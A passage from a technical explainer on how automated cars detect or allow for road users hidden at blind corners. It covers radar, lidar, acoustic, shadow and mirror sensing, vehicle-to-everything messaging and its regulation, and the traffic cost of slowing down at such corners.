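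The geometry limits how much warning the reflection can give. If a second row of houses faces the narrow street, 6 metres from the first, the reflection in that facade works like a second radar. For a radar in the middle of the bumper, this second radar would be 10 metres from the corner house instead of 2. The car could then detect the cyclist from 7.6 metres instead of 4.4, about 0.4 seconds earlier. The highest speed from which it could stop in time would rise from 8.5 to 15 km/h, assuming that the radar always detected the cyclist.

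In practice, the cyclist would also be riding straight at that facade, whereas Scheiner and colleagues assume that the person is moving parallel to the wall, as on a road beside it. They need this assumption to get the full velocity, because radar measures speed only along the signal's path. The far wall of the side street would fit the assumption and give nearly the same warning, at 7 metres.

Parked cars are harder to use as reflectors because they are small, curved and missing from maps. In *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) describe software that outlines each parked car in a camera image, estimates its distance, and corrects that estimate with radar points from the car's surface. It can then trace the path of an echo from a pedestrian between two parked cars. They tested it on recordings from city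 streets and report that it detected pedestrians earlier.

If the software fails to detect the parked car in the image, it can treat a reflected echo as a direct one and put the pedestrian in the wrong place. Kim and colleagues therefore average the positions of parked cars over five camera frames. They also stop updating those positions once the system detects a pedestrian, because the pedestrian disturbs the measurements.

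#### Longer waves and indoor tests

Rough walls scatter 77 GHz radar in many directions, which weakens the reflection. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *X-band Radar Non-Line-of-Sight Imaging*, used 10 GHz radar instead. Its waves are 3 centimetres long, and the same walls reflect them more like a mirror. Their prototype located hidden cars outdoors at up to 40 metres. At 30 km/h, that distance would give almost 5 seconds of warning, far more than the car needs.

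However, the prototype is far from giving a dependable warning. It scored 0.20 on real scenes and 0.45 in simulation on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of what is there and reports little that is not. Each scan takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 2.5 metres. Du and colleagues averaged several scans of stationary scenes to reduce the noise. The radar's speed measurement was too coarse to use. It could not distinguish speeds less than about 21 m/s (76 km/h) apart, so it could not tell an approaching car from a parked one.

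Their simulations also show why engineers use reflections rather than look through walls. At 10 GHz, passing through a 40-centimetre concrete wall cut the wave's intensity by a factor of more than a billion, while reflection cut it only about sixfold.

Indoors, radar can reconstruct more of the hidden scene. For *HoloRadar*, Lai, Lan and Zhao (2025) put a single radar on a mobile robot at the University of Pennsylvania. One neural network estimates how far the signal travelled at each bounce, and a second traces the bounces back to build a three-dimensional map of the hidden corridor and anyone in it. They recorded 28,000 scans at 32 corners in five buildings, with a person behind each corner. The corners averaged 2.2 metres wide, so the signal travelled a much shorter distance than it would on a street. Penn Engineering's *Robots That Can See Around Corners Using Radio Signals and AI* (2026)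 says that the team has not yet studied junctions and city streets.

In October, Cheon, Garg and Dave (2026) reported average errors of 9 cm in position and under 2 cm/s in speed in *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar*. Their radar stood still in front of a sheet of drywall and tracked a robot moving at up to 1 m/s, mostly within a square 1.5 metres across. To remove background echoes, they first measured the scene without the robot. A moving car cannot do this, because it passes each corner from a slightly different position and cannot know whether the street was empty when it took the measurement.

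The radar's speed signal also weakens when someone slows down, turns or stops, as Cheon and colleagues note. A system that ignores stationary objects would not detect the child standing behind the house until she started to run, when she is 1 metre from the car's street. Radar reflection also fails where there is no suitable wall, such as on a crest or at a corner bounded by a hedge. A panel that steers the radar beam into the side street could replace the missing wall, but someone would have to install it in the street. *Around-the-corner Radar Sensing Using Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface* (Yasmeen, Kundu and Ram, 2026) used such a panel to detect the movements of a hidden person walking.

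### Laser light scattered round a corner

Lidar can use walls and road surfaces in a similar way, but light waves are so short that nearly every surface is rough to them and scatters them in all directions. Only a tiny part of the light continues towards the hidden person. To be detected, this light must hit a visible surface, then the person, then the visible surface again before it reaches the sensor. Its arrival time gives the length of the path, but several hidden positions can give the same length.

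According to Scheiner and colleagues, laser light returning from round the corner weakens with the fourth power of the distance to the reflecting wall, so doubling the distance leaves one sixteenth of the signal. A stronger laser would help, but it would exceed the eye-safety limit. They note that even laboratory systems a thousand times above that limit cover only a few metres, and that scanning and reconstruction can take minutes. Daylight makes detection harder because the detectors count single photons and cannot tell laser light from sunlight. The optical systems that Du and colleagues compare have ranges of 2 to 6 metres. A car at 30 km/h covers 6 metres in 0.7 seconds, before its brakes would act.

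Young, Batagoda and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Navigation by Imaging Hidden Objects using Single-Photon LiDAR*, simulated a full-size car turning a blind corner towards a hidden cyclist in reflective clothing. The car kept a constant speed and could avoid the cyclist only by steering. Across 200 runs, single-photon lidar reduced the collision rate by 1% at 29 to 32 km/h, 14% at 32 to 36 km/h and 9% at 36 to 40 km/h. At the highest speeds, a car with ordinary lidar hit the cyclist every time, and a car with single-photon lidar still did so in about nine in ten runs. A car that also braked might have done better.

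A real-world test used a small two-wheeled robot in an L-shaped corridor. A cheap commercial sensor located a hidden object to within 10 centimetres, and the robot finished in less than half the time it needed with direct sensing alone. But the sensor can follow light only over a total path of 10 metres, so the object had to be within 5 metres. The object was also reflective and the training data came from the same corridor, so a child in a dark coat on a sunny street would be much harder to detect.

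### Hearing an approaching vehicle

Sound bends round corners and reflects off walls much better than light does, and a hidden vehicle makes its own noise. In *Hearing What You Cannot See* (2021), Schulz, Mattar and colleagues at Delft University of Technology mounted an array of microphones on the roof of a research car. The software estimates the directions sound arrives from, including reflections off nearby walls. It then classifies the scene as having a vehicle approaching from the left, one approaching from the right, one in view, or none.

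With the research car standing still, the system classified correctly 92% of the time, and it reached the same accuracy as a camera-based detector more than a second sooner. With the car moving, accuracy fell to 84%, even when the researchers trained and tested the system on the same type of street. Results also varied between types of street, because walls change the pattern of sound.

The extra second makes a large difference at a tight corner. Suppose a car comes out of the side street at 30 km/h, along the same path as the cyclist. The automated car's roof sensor detects it 0.3 seconds before the collision. With one more second, an automated car approaching at 30 km/h would slow to about 22 km/h before impact, and the highest speed from which it could stop would rise from 2 to about 18 km/h. The microphones detect only which side the other car is on, not its distance or speed, so the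 automated car would have to brake without knowing how close it was.

Microphones miss the people who are most at risk at a blind corner. A cyclist makes no engine noise, a child standing behind a house makes no useful sound, and an electric car is quiet at low speed. Wind, rain, roadworks and a lorry in the next lane can all mask the sound of an approaching car. On a crest, where radar has no wall to reflect off, microphones might pick up an oncoming car, but they would not detect a broken-down car with its engine off.

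### Moving shadows

A person or vehicle behind a corner also changes the light on the ground in front of the corner. *Infrastructure-free NLoS Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Cars* (Naser, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2019), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a system that uses a camera to detect these changes. The software aligns successive images so that the same patch of ground stays in the same place, amplifies small differences in brightness and decides whether something is moving behind the corner.

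In a parking garage, the system detected an approaching car 0.72 seconds earlier than lidar did. On the narrow street, that much extra warning would let the car stop for the cyclist from about 14 km/h instead of 3 km/h. A car travelling at 30 km/h would still hit the cyclist at 26 km/h. The system classified only about 70% of the scenes correctly, while guessing would get half right if half of them contained danger.

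The method needs a light source behind the hidden person, a surface that shows the shadow, and few other moving shadows. Garages with fixed lamps and smooth floors provide all three. On an overcast day a child casts hardly any shadow, and on a sunny day the shadow may fall away from the car. Trees, clouds and passing headlights also change the light on the road. Penn Engineering cites this dependence on lighting as a reason to use radio waves.

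### Reading a traffic mirror

Some blind junctions have a convex mirror in which an ordinary camera can see the hidden street. The image is clear, unlike the faint reflections used by laser systems, but very small. If the mirror has a radius of curvature of 3 metres, and a car and a cyclist are each 20 metres from it, the cyclist looks as small to the car's camera as one seen directly from about 300 metres away. Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues note in *Traffic Mirror-Aware POMDP Behavior Planning for Autonomous Urban Driving* that a slight error in the mirror's assumed position or angle greatly changes where the cyclist seems to be.

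These researchers, from the supplier ZF and the Technical University of Munich, therefore don't try to measure the cyclist's position. A detailed map lists each mirror and the lanes it shows. The camera software only has to estimate the probability, *P*, that something is approaching in the mirror. The planning program already gives each phantom road user a probability of appearing, which depends on the place, and adjusts it by

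tanh(5 × (*P* − 0.5))

This value is close to +1 if the software has high confidence that something is coming, 0 if the evidence is inconclusive, and close to −1 if the software has high confidence that nothing is coming. The program adds this value to the phantom's probability and keeps the total between 0 and 1.

In simulation, the program drove through an empty blind junction at a fairly steady speed, while a version that ignored the mirror braked and crept forward. When a hidden vehicle was coming, the program slowed down and gave way. The program can also reward the car for keeping the mirror in view. When a truck ahead blocked the mirror, the car dropped back until the mirror was visible again.

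The simulator supplied the mirror readings, so the tests do not show whether a camera could produce them. The formula also relies too heavily on these readings. If the phantom's probability is 0.3 and the camera software gives a 40% chance that something is approaching, the adjustment is −0.46. The program then sets the phantom's probability to zero and drives as if the street were empty. Rain, frost or dirt on the mirror could cause a reading like that.

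If a car could reliably read a mirror at a junction, it could detect a cyclist 20 metres up the side street. At 5 m/s, the cyclist would be 4 seconds from the junction, which is ample warning for a car at 30 km/h. But this works only where there is a mirror, and the mirror shows only the area it was installed to cover, so it would not reveal a child between two parked vans further along.

### When the sensor detects nothing

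A car should be quicker to slow down when a sensor detects a hazard than to speed up when the sensor detects nothing. Slowing down for a cyclist who isn't there delays the car by a few seconds, but speeding up when the sensor has missed a cyclist can cause a serious crash.

In the earlier example of a gap between parked vans, someone steps out once in 10,000 passes and a cautious car hits someone once in a million passes. We can now add a sensor that misses 40% of the people who step out, and assume the car always stops for those it detects.

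- If the car keeps its cautious speed, collisions fall to one in 2.5 million passes.
- If the car speeds up whenever the sensor is silent, to a speed at which it hits everyone the sensor misses, collisions rise to one in 25,000 passes. That is 40 times as many as with no sensor at all.

To drive that fast without causing more collisions than before, the car would need a sensor that misses no more than 1% of people. Showing this with reasonable confidence takes about 300 encounters without a miss. Scheiner and colleagues' dataset had 100 sequences, only 20 of them for testing, and their system made many errors.

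An average miss rate is not enough either, because misses are concentrated at particular corners. Where a radar has no wall to bounce its signal off, it will miss everyone. The software would have to recognize when the radar cannot detect anything and mark the space as unobserved, as it does for lidar. A radar that maps the hidden walls, as the Pennsylvania system does indoors, offers a partial check. If the far wall of the side street appears in the map, the signal has reached that part of the street, though a person there might still reflect too little of it to be detected.

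False alarms also limit how strongly a car should react. Scheiner and colleagues' radar takes a measurement every 22.6 milliseconds, so one false detection per thousand measurements would mean a false alarm about every 23 seconds. Waiting for five detections in a row would remove most of them but delay the reaction by about 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about 1 metre. The car could also ease off at the first faint echo and brake hard only when the evidence is strong. Easing off early has little downside, and it brings the car down to speeds at which even half a second of warning helps.

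### What is already on the road

Many production cars have corner radars and wide-angle front cameras that warn drivers of crossing traffic as the car edges out of a side road or parking space. These sensors need a direct line of sight, so they help only once the front of the car has reached the corner. Nissan has also sold a collision warning whose radar detects the second car ahead, which the car in front may hide, but it does not cover side streets.

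The systems that detect hazards round corners are still research projects. Scheiner and colleagues' radar and the Delft microphones came closest to normal driving, as both were tested on full-size cars in real streets. The bumper radar also needs no unusual hardware. Similar sensors cost a few hundred dollars as development kits in 2019, and much less in mass production. The laser system has run only on a small robot, the Pennsylvania radar has been tested only indoors, and the mirror planner has run only in simulation.

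## Can the street or other vehicles warn the car?

A cyclist hidden from an automated car by a house may be visible to a camera across the junction, or to a van waiting in the side street. Vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), meaning radio messages among vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users, could warn the car. A V2X signal has to travel round the corner only once, while a radar signal must go there and back. In a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, NHTSA noted that vehicles can receive V2X signals round corners and in bad weather or poor light.

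### Two kinds of message

In self-announcement, a vehicle broadcasts its own speed, heading and brake status. Any equipped vehicle in range can then work out whether the two vehicles' paths will cross, but it learns only about the sender.

In collective perception, a vehicle or roadside unit shares what its sensors detect, including people who carry no radio. The European standards body ETSI has defined a format for these messages, which *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026) describes. Each message contains the time, the sender's position and a list of objects with their types and positions. The sender may add each object's speed and a confidence level, and may describe its sensors and the area they cover.

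At a blind corner, a list of detected objects that includes no cyclist does not show that the side street is empty, so the car also needs to know which area the sender observed. According to *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* (2025), the 2023 version of the message format replaced a section on free space with one on perceived regions, where the sender can report that its view falls short of its sensors' normal range. If the car does not know which area was observed, it has to keep treating the side street as hidden.

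Senders may also leave objects out of their messages to save radio capacity. Under the rules described in *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a newly detected object always goes into the next message, but a vehicle whose state has barely changed may be left out for up to 1 second. The receiving car therefore has to keep track of a van waiting in the side street even when the latest message omits it.

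### From a roadside lidar to the brakes

Suppose the town puts a lidar at the corner of the narrow street, with a view 40 metres up the side street. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured most of the delays in such a system on a Tokyo university campus in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*. The table adds the wait for the next message to these delays. ETSI allows 100 to 1,000 milliseconds between messages, and the interval is normally 100, according to *Real-world Latency Analysis of Vehicular Visible Light Communication* (2026).

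| Step | Delay | Distance a cyclist covers at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside software turns lidar data into a list of objects | 29 ms | 0.14 m |
| Wait for the next message | up to 100 ms | up to 0.50 m |
| Radio transmission | 9 ms | 0.04 m |
| Program chooses a response | 42 ms | 0.21 m |
| Car begins to respond | about 100 ms | 0.50 m |
| Total | up to 279 ms | up to 1.4 m |

In the Tokyo trial, the roadside computer chose the response and sent commands to the car, so the steps came in a different order, but the total is the same. The first three steps take up to 0.14 seconds and deliver the report to the car's planning program.

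Delays can be longer if the sender is another car with a weaker computer. In *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), on-board processing limited the car to fewer than five messages a second. *Ufil* (2026), a roadside tracking system, kept the median delay below 100 milliseconds in simulation and in a small-scale testbed, but had occasional outliers when messages arrived in bursts.

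The reported position is also slightly wrong. The car has to convert it into its own coordinates, so errors in the sender's position and in the car's own position both affect the result. The effect of an error in direction grows with distance, and an error of 0.3 degrees shifts an object 30 metres away by 16 centimetres. A roadside unit has an advantage over another vehicle because it is fixed in place, so engineers can survey its position once.

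Suppose the message places the cyclist 9 metres up the side street, to within 0.3 metres, and the program assumes that cyclists ride at up to 8 m/s. After 0.14 seconds, the cyclist must be between 7.6 and 9.3 metres from the junction. Before the message, the program had to allow for a cyclist anywhere beyond its own view, which ended less than a metre past the corner.

If the message reports that the whole 40 metres is empty, the nearest possible phantom vehicle is at the end of that stretch. Allowing for the delay and the position error, a vehicle doing 30 km/h could be no closer than about 38.6 metres. The car stuck at this junction needed to see 26 metres before it could cross, so it could now go.

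Reports from two senders can further narrow the pedestrian's possible position. *Shared Situational Awareness with V2X Communication and Set-membership Estimation* (2023) treats each report as a region that must contain the pedestrian. If a roadside unit places someone 8.6 to 9.4 metres from the corner and a van places them at 9.1 to 10.1 metres, they must be between 9.1 and 9.4 metres away, provided the error limits are right. If the two regions don't overlap, at least one report is wrong.

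If the car is travelling at 30 km/h and takes 1 second to respond after the message arrives, the roadside lidar must detect the cyclist about 1.8 seconds before the collision would happen for the car to stop in time. The cyclist is then 9 metres up the side street, well within the lidar's view. The lidar would also detect the child standing still behind the house, whom a radar that looks only for moving echoes would miss.

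### What trials on real streets have found

In Ulm-Lehr, Germany, a house hides the main road from drivers who have to give way. Müller, Strohbeck and colleagues tested an automated car there in real traffic (*Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors*, 2021). Roadside cameras and lidar covered about 85 metres, or 10 seconds of driving at the 30 km/h limit. A server combined the detections, predicted where each vehicle would go and sent the result to the car over a mobile network in 10 to 20 milliseconds.

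The car could then time its approach to join the main road without stopping. It passed ahead of other vehicles, merged between or behind them, or waited at the line when there was no gap. When several drivers on the main road turned off unexpectedly, it changed its plan and used the gap they left. Müller and colleagues did not run the same car without roadside data, so the trial shows that the method works on a public road but not how much time it saves or how much it reduces risk.

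In Japan, a bus on a 2.6-kilometre route in Kashiwa-no-ha began Level 4 service on 13 January 2026. Slides from PATREC (2026), an Australian transport research centre, list parked vehicles and side streets with poor visibility among the route's difficulties. *The End of CooL4* (Tsukada and Javanmardi, 2026) describes a right turn, which in Japan crosses the oncoming lane, at a junction with roadside sensors. The bus turns at 3 km/h without sensor data, in case someone is crossing, and at 12 km/h if the sensors show that the danger area is clear.

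The researchers simulated 1,133 turns, with pedestrians and cyclists based on a 12-hour count at the junction.

| People crossing | Time to pass without roadside data | Time with roadside data | Fewer vehicles stuck behind the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 26 s | 12 s | 85% |
| Few | about 26 s | 18 s | 51% |
| Normal for the junction | about 26 s | 21.5 s | 38% |
| Always someone | about 26 s | about 26 s | not given |

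The gain from the sensors depends on how often the danger area is empty and on the speed chosen for a bus without them. A bus that could safely turn at 6 km/h unaided would gain less.

In Yu and colleagues' Tokyo campus trial, a small automated car stopped 8.5 metres from a pedestrian when a roadside computer steered and braked it from 25 metres away, and 3.2 metres from the pedestrian when it planned its own response. Roadside control also cut its time through the junction from 15.2 seconds to 12.1. The car received the roadside detections even when it planned its own response, so these results don't measure the value of a warning. The second vehicle in the trial existed only in software.

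In the Swedish study *Share the Unseen*, Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2025) had vehicles share the areas they had observed as well as the objects in them. The receiving vehicle used reachable sets to account for the age of each report. With this information, it drove less conservatively in simulation and in tests at the truck maker Scania. None of these trials was large enough to measure a change in crashes.

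### When shared data makes detection worse

Researchers also test collective perception on recordings, usually with methods that share a neural network's intermediate results instead of a finished list of objects. The receiving car's software merges these results with its own before detecting objects. This can reveal objects that neither vehicle would have detected alone, but it is sensitive to misalignment between the two sets of results.

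*CoAnchor* (2026) reports how one such method, TraF-Align, performed in a simulated benchmark with a 100-millisecond delay. The scores are average precision out of 100, measured under a loose and a strict requirement for how closely a detection must match the true position.

| Error in the sender's position and direction | Loose match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| Car alone, no shared data | 84.5 | 78.6 |
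| None | 96.7 | 92.1 |
| 0.3 m and 0.3° | 89.5 | 73.8 |
| 0.6 m and 0.6° | 84.1 | 69.0 |

With a position error of 0.3 metres, the shared data still helped the car find objects but made it worse at locating them exactly. At 0.6 metres, the car would have done better without the shared data. In simulation, correcting for position errors kept the car's score for exact location above what it achieved alone. On V2V4Real, a set of recordings from real vehicles, shared data with this correction gave no stable gain, and with larger errors it could perform worse than the car alone.

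Longer delays do similar damage. In simulated tests, the method in *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) coped with delays of up to about 0.3 seconds but did much worse at 0.7. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) compared two methods on DAIR-V2X, a set of recordings from vehicle and roadside sensors on Chinese roads. With a delay of half a second, both methods detected vehicles that were not there, and the older one often showed the same vehicle twice or in the wrong place. A car at 50 km/h moves 7 metres in half a second, so combining old and new data can easily make one car look like two.

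Newer designs cope better with position errors and lost data. The system in *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) lines up the senders' views by matching their contents. On real recordings with position errors of up to 1 metre and 1 degree, it scored 65.7, compared with 61.4 for an established method. Losing 30% of the data packets at random lowered its score by only 0.6 points. It took 45 milliseconds to go from lidar capture to finished detection.

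All these scores average over many objects, most of them irrelevant to a blind corner. Small, distant pedestrians are the hardest case for roadside sensors too. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) found that 83% of the pedestrians in its roadside data appeared small in the image.

The placement of roadside sensors can determine whether they prevent a collision. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulated Euro NCAP crash tests at a junction with several roadside units. When a car turned across a cyclist's path, the roadside cameras pointed elsewhere, so individual units prevented 0 to 25% of the collisions, compared with 33% for the car's own sensors. When a cyclist crossed from the near side, all the units together prevented up to about 95%. At a junction in Kashiwa-no-ha, Tsukada and Javanmardi found that trees hid part of an existing lidar's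 view and recommended adding a second lidar across the junction.

### Who would send the message?

Self-announcement works only between equipped road users. If a share *p* of vehicles is equipped, both vehicles in a random meeting are equipped with probability *p*². If the automated car already has a radio, the probability rises to *p*, because only the other vehicle might lack one. With collective perception, one equipped bystander who can see the hidden person is enough to report them. The last column assumes that three vehicles can see the person.

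| Share of vehicles equipped | Both of two random vehicles | Other vehicle, if the automated car is equipped | At least one of three bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 9% | 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% | 99% |

The share of vehicles with radios rises slowly. If every new vehicle had a radio and one in fifteen vehicles were replaced each year, the share would take four and a half years to reach 30%. Even if all vehicles announced themselves by radio, the car would get no warning of a child on foot unless the child carried a transmitter.

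The bystander column is also optimistic, because a quiet side street may have no other vehicles in it. *Set-Membership Estimation in Shared Situational Awareness for Automated Vehicles in Occluded Scenarios* (2021) considers this problem for a bus approaching a zebra crossing behind a parked truck, and adds roadside units to solve it. A roadside unit is always there, but it covers only its own corner, and a town has to buy it, power it, keep its lens clean and protect its computer from attack. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is trying to cut costs by using ordinary single-lens cameras to send positions and speeds to automated buses, according to Telematics Wire. A town would probably start with junctions where many buses or taxis pass, and leave most gaps between parked vans without units.

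#### The stalled American mandate

In January 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring all new light vehicles to broadcast their presence by radio, but the requirement was never adopted. Most organisations that commented supported the proposal, while most individuals who commented had concerns about cybersecurity, privacy or the health effects of radio waves. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *V2V Mandate Nixed* cited an estimate of $108 billion in long-term costs.

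NHTSA had based its proposal on DSRC, a short-range radio system designed for vehicles. Its rival, C-V2X, grew out of mobile phone technology but lets vehicles exchange messages directly, without a phone mast. In November 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US radio, gave 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for transport to unlicensed uses and required the rest to move to C-V2X. NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023, saying that it would need significant further analysis before deciding whether a standard was appropriate. No US rule requires these radios in new cars today.

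The FCC (2024) has since adopted final rules for C-V2X in the remaining 30 megahertz. Since February 2025, new licences have covered only C-V2X, and the older roadside units have to shut down on 14 December 2026, according to the FCC (2025). The agency refused to reimburse owners for replacing them (Fitzgerald and Harper, *US FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment*), so a state that invested early has to pay for both the old units and their replacements.

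METRO Magazine reports that Georgia had more than 1,200 connected junctions with traffic lights and a 10-year funding plan to equip the remaining ones on its state routes. But a connected traffic light may only broadcast its signal timing and not detect pedestrians.

#### China and other countries

China is moving towards a C-V2X mandate. RFID世界网's *C-V2X强制国标要来了* (2026), a report on a Chinese trade site, says a July 2026 draft rule would require C-V2X units in all new commercial buses, coaches and lorries from 25 months after the rule takes effect. An unnamed industry source said work had also begun on a mandatory standard for vehicles in general. Government plans from August and September call for roadside units at city junctions and motorway ramps. The 2027 edition of China's car safety ratings will have six C-V2X tests instead of three, including one with a crossing vehicle hidden from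 view. These plans could quickly raise the share of vehicles with C-V2X, but they are not yet evidence of fewer crashes.

India made the radio spectrum for such messages licence-free in June 2026, according to Gujarat Samachar's *હવેથી વાહનો એકબીજા સાથે વાતચીત કરી શકશે*. Most large markets are settling on frequencies around 5.9 GHz, but Japan uses 760 MHz, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm to add Japanese V2X frequency to Snapdragon auto chips*. Carmakers therefore need radios that support both.

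### Can a car rely on a message that might not arrive?

Some developers design cars that need no outside help. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's RSS framework, relies entirely on the car's own assumptions about hidden space. Such a car can drive on streets with no roadside equipment, and nobody can mislead it with a forged message. Wang and colleagues add that messages from other vehicles or the roadside cannot resolve every occlusion, so the car needs a way to cope without them.

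The drawback is that the car has to drive more slowly even where help is available. RSS also judges the car only from the moment a road user becomes visible to it. Under a literal reading, a car that ignored a roadside warning about a cyclist would be no more to blame than one that never received the warning.

A car can use messages without depending on them if it slows down by default and goes faster only when a message allows it. The bus in Kashiwa-no-ha works this way, turning at 3 km/h unless the sensors report a clear area. The car in Ulm-Lehr keeps outside data separate from its own detections. Otherwise, a server could send one of the car's own mistakes back to it, and the car would treat it as independent confirmation. The car also gives the outside data a reliability value that affects the estimated risk of each plan, and it always has a fail-safe plan available.

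The same rule works on the narrow street. At 30 km/h, the car can still stop until it is 13.7 metres from the side street. From there, it needs 2.8 seconds to clear the junction. If the roadside lidar reported 40 metres of empty side street, a vehicle just beyond that stretch, travelling at 30 km/h, would need 4.8 seconds to reach the junction. The car can continue if its latest report is less than about 2 seconds old, and it brakes if the report is older. A lost message delays the car but does not cause a collision.

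Tests that drop messages therefore mostly measure how useful a system is. *ITS Fairy* (2026) simulates roadside warnings where buildings block the view, and drops each warning independently at a fixed rate. If 30% of messages are lost this way, three in a row are lost only 2.7% of the time. A power cut at the roadside unit would stop every message, but under the 2-second rule the car would slow down as it does at any other corner.

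A false report that the street is empty is more dangerous. If the car speeds up because of such reports, the 1% limit on missed people from the parked-van example applies to the roadside sensor too. In Tsukada and Javanmardi's simulation, even four lidars together detected pedestrians 80 to 100% of the time, depending on where the pedestrians stood. A second sensor helps less if the same tree or heavy rain affects both. A digital signature can prove which unit sent a message, but the message can still be wrong if the unit's lens was dirty.

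Even a correct report that the side street is empty does not cover people indoors. If a front door opens onto the side street 3 metres from the corner, a child running out at 10 km/h reaches the car's street in 1.1 seconds. The lidar would detect the child at once, but a car at 30 km/h needs about 1.8 seconds' notice to stop, so it would have to drive more slowly at such a corner despite the report.

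## What does caution cost, and can streets be changed to reduce it?

At corners where no sensor or message can rule out a hidden road user, an automated car has to slow down on every pass, including the many when nobody is there. Suppose a car slows from 30 to 10 km/h for a 15-metre stretch, braking and accelerating at 2 m/s². The time it loses is

(*V* − *v*)² / (*aV*) + *L*/*v* − *L*/*V*

where *V* is its normal speed, *v* is its lowest speed, *a* is the rate of braking and accelerating, and *L* is the length of the slow stretch. Braking and accelerating cost 1.9 seconds and the slow stretch costs 3.6, so the car loses about 5.5 seconds. Six such corners in a kilometre add 33 seconds to a trip that would take 120 seconds at a steady 30 km/h.

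The table gives the delay for other speeds. The last column shows how many cars an hour could pass in one lane if every car slowed down, assuming cars 4.5 metres long that keep 2 metres apart when stationary and follow 1.2 seconds behind one another when moving.

| Lowest speed | Delay at one corner | Delay at six corners | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | none | none | 1,800 |
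| 20 km/h | 1.4 s | 8 s | 1,500 |
| 10 km/h | 5.5 s | 33 s | 1,000 |
| 5 km/h | 11.9 s | 71 s | 600 |
| 3 km/h | 19.6 s | 117 s | 400 |

The length of the slow stretch matters as much as the lowest speed. A car that crawls at 3 km/h for only 2 metres also loses 5.5 seconds. Better sensor positions shorten the crawl, so they can save a lot of time without making the car less careful. The choice of planning program matters too. Zheng and colleagues compared three planners at a simulated junction, and the fastest beat the slowest by about as much time as a car loses at one cautious corner.

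### From one car to a whole street

The cars behind also lose time if they cannot overtake. On a street with 600 evenly spaced cars an hour, there are 6 seconds between cars, and drivers can shorten that gap to about 2. If one car loses 5.5 seconds, the next loses 1.5 and the one after loses nothing. At 1,200 cars an hour, six cars lose a total of almost 18 seconds. Most narrow residential streets carry far less traffic than that, so a cautious car there mainly delays its own passengers.

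The first few automated cars that slow down at a blind corner delay the most additional drivers, because later ones mostly follow traffic that is already slow. Suppose cars travel in tight groups of five, and only the automated ones slow down at the corner. A car then has to slow down if it or any car ahead of it in the group is automated. When 10% of cars are automated, 26% of all cars have to slow down. The share rises to 61% when 30% are automated, and to 81% when 50% are. Human drivers also slow down somewhat at blind corners, which would reduce the delay that automated cars add.

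At a junction with traffic lights, the number of cars that get through a green depends on the time between one car and the next as the queue moves off. With the values in the table, about 15 cars get through a 30-second green at 30 km/h, but only about 8 if each car passes the corner at 10 km/h.

Published traffic simulations mostly examine how closely automated cars can follow one another, and their results conflict. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) reviews earlier work on adaptive cruise control. In one study, congestion disappeared when a quarter of the cars had it, while another found that it was unlikely to change motorway capacity much. In *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019), capacity improved once there were enough connected automated cars, but the paper also describes a different approach under which capacity was significantly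 lower until such cars were in the majority.

*Optimizing Signalized Intersections Performance under Conventional and Automated Vehicles Traffic* (2017) reports 3,000 simulated runs at a four-way junction with traffic lights, with automated cars making up 30 to 100% of the traffic. Capacity rose as the time between departing cars fell. A car that hesitates at a hidden crossing lengthens that time, so the gain in capacity depends on the automated cars not needing to hesitate.

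These simulations do not show how much blind corners would slow traffic across a city. The closest evidence is the simulated bus at Kashiwa-no-ha, which held up fewer vehicles when roadside sensors let it turn faster, but that result covers only one junction and one unusually slow bus.

### Braking for nothing visible

A driver following an automated car may see an empty road ahead and not expect the car to brake. Suppose the follower is 10 metres behind at 30 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to respond, and then brakes at the same rate as the automated car. If the automated car slows to 10 km/h, the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres to 1.7 metres. If the automated car instead makes an emergency stop at 6.5 m/s², the follower hits it at about 20 km/h.

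How the car slows down therefore matters. When it brakes gently, a follower who reacts late can make up for it by braking harder. Planning ahead avoids needless emergency braking, as in the crest simulation. Park and colleagues also found that a speed limit that allowed for hidden road users cut a passenger discomfort score by up to a factor of five, compared with a car that made no allowance and had to brake late. This is evidence that good planning could reduce rear-end collisions, but the score does not measure crashes.

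Slow automated cars also create a danger when other drivers overtake them. A driver at 30 km/h who passes an automated car doing 10 km/h needs to gain about 19 metres on it, which covers the length of both cars and a 5-metre gap before and after passing. This takes 3.4 seconds and 28 metres of road, often in the lane for oncoming traffic. The slow car also blocks the overtaking driver's view. If a child steps out and the automated car stops in time, the child may walk on past its front and into the path of the overtaking car.

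It is unclear how often impatience leads to such manoeuvres. The British warning about aggressive driving around overcautious cars was one respondent's opinion, and the Japanese drivers who overrode a simulated car were worried, not impatient. Owners can press the accelerator if their car annoys them, but robotaxi passengers can only complain or use another service next time.

### Robotaxis that drive more assertively

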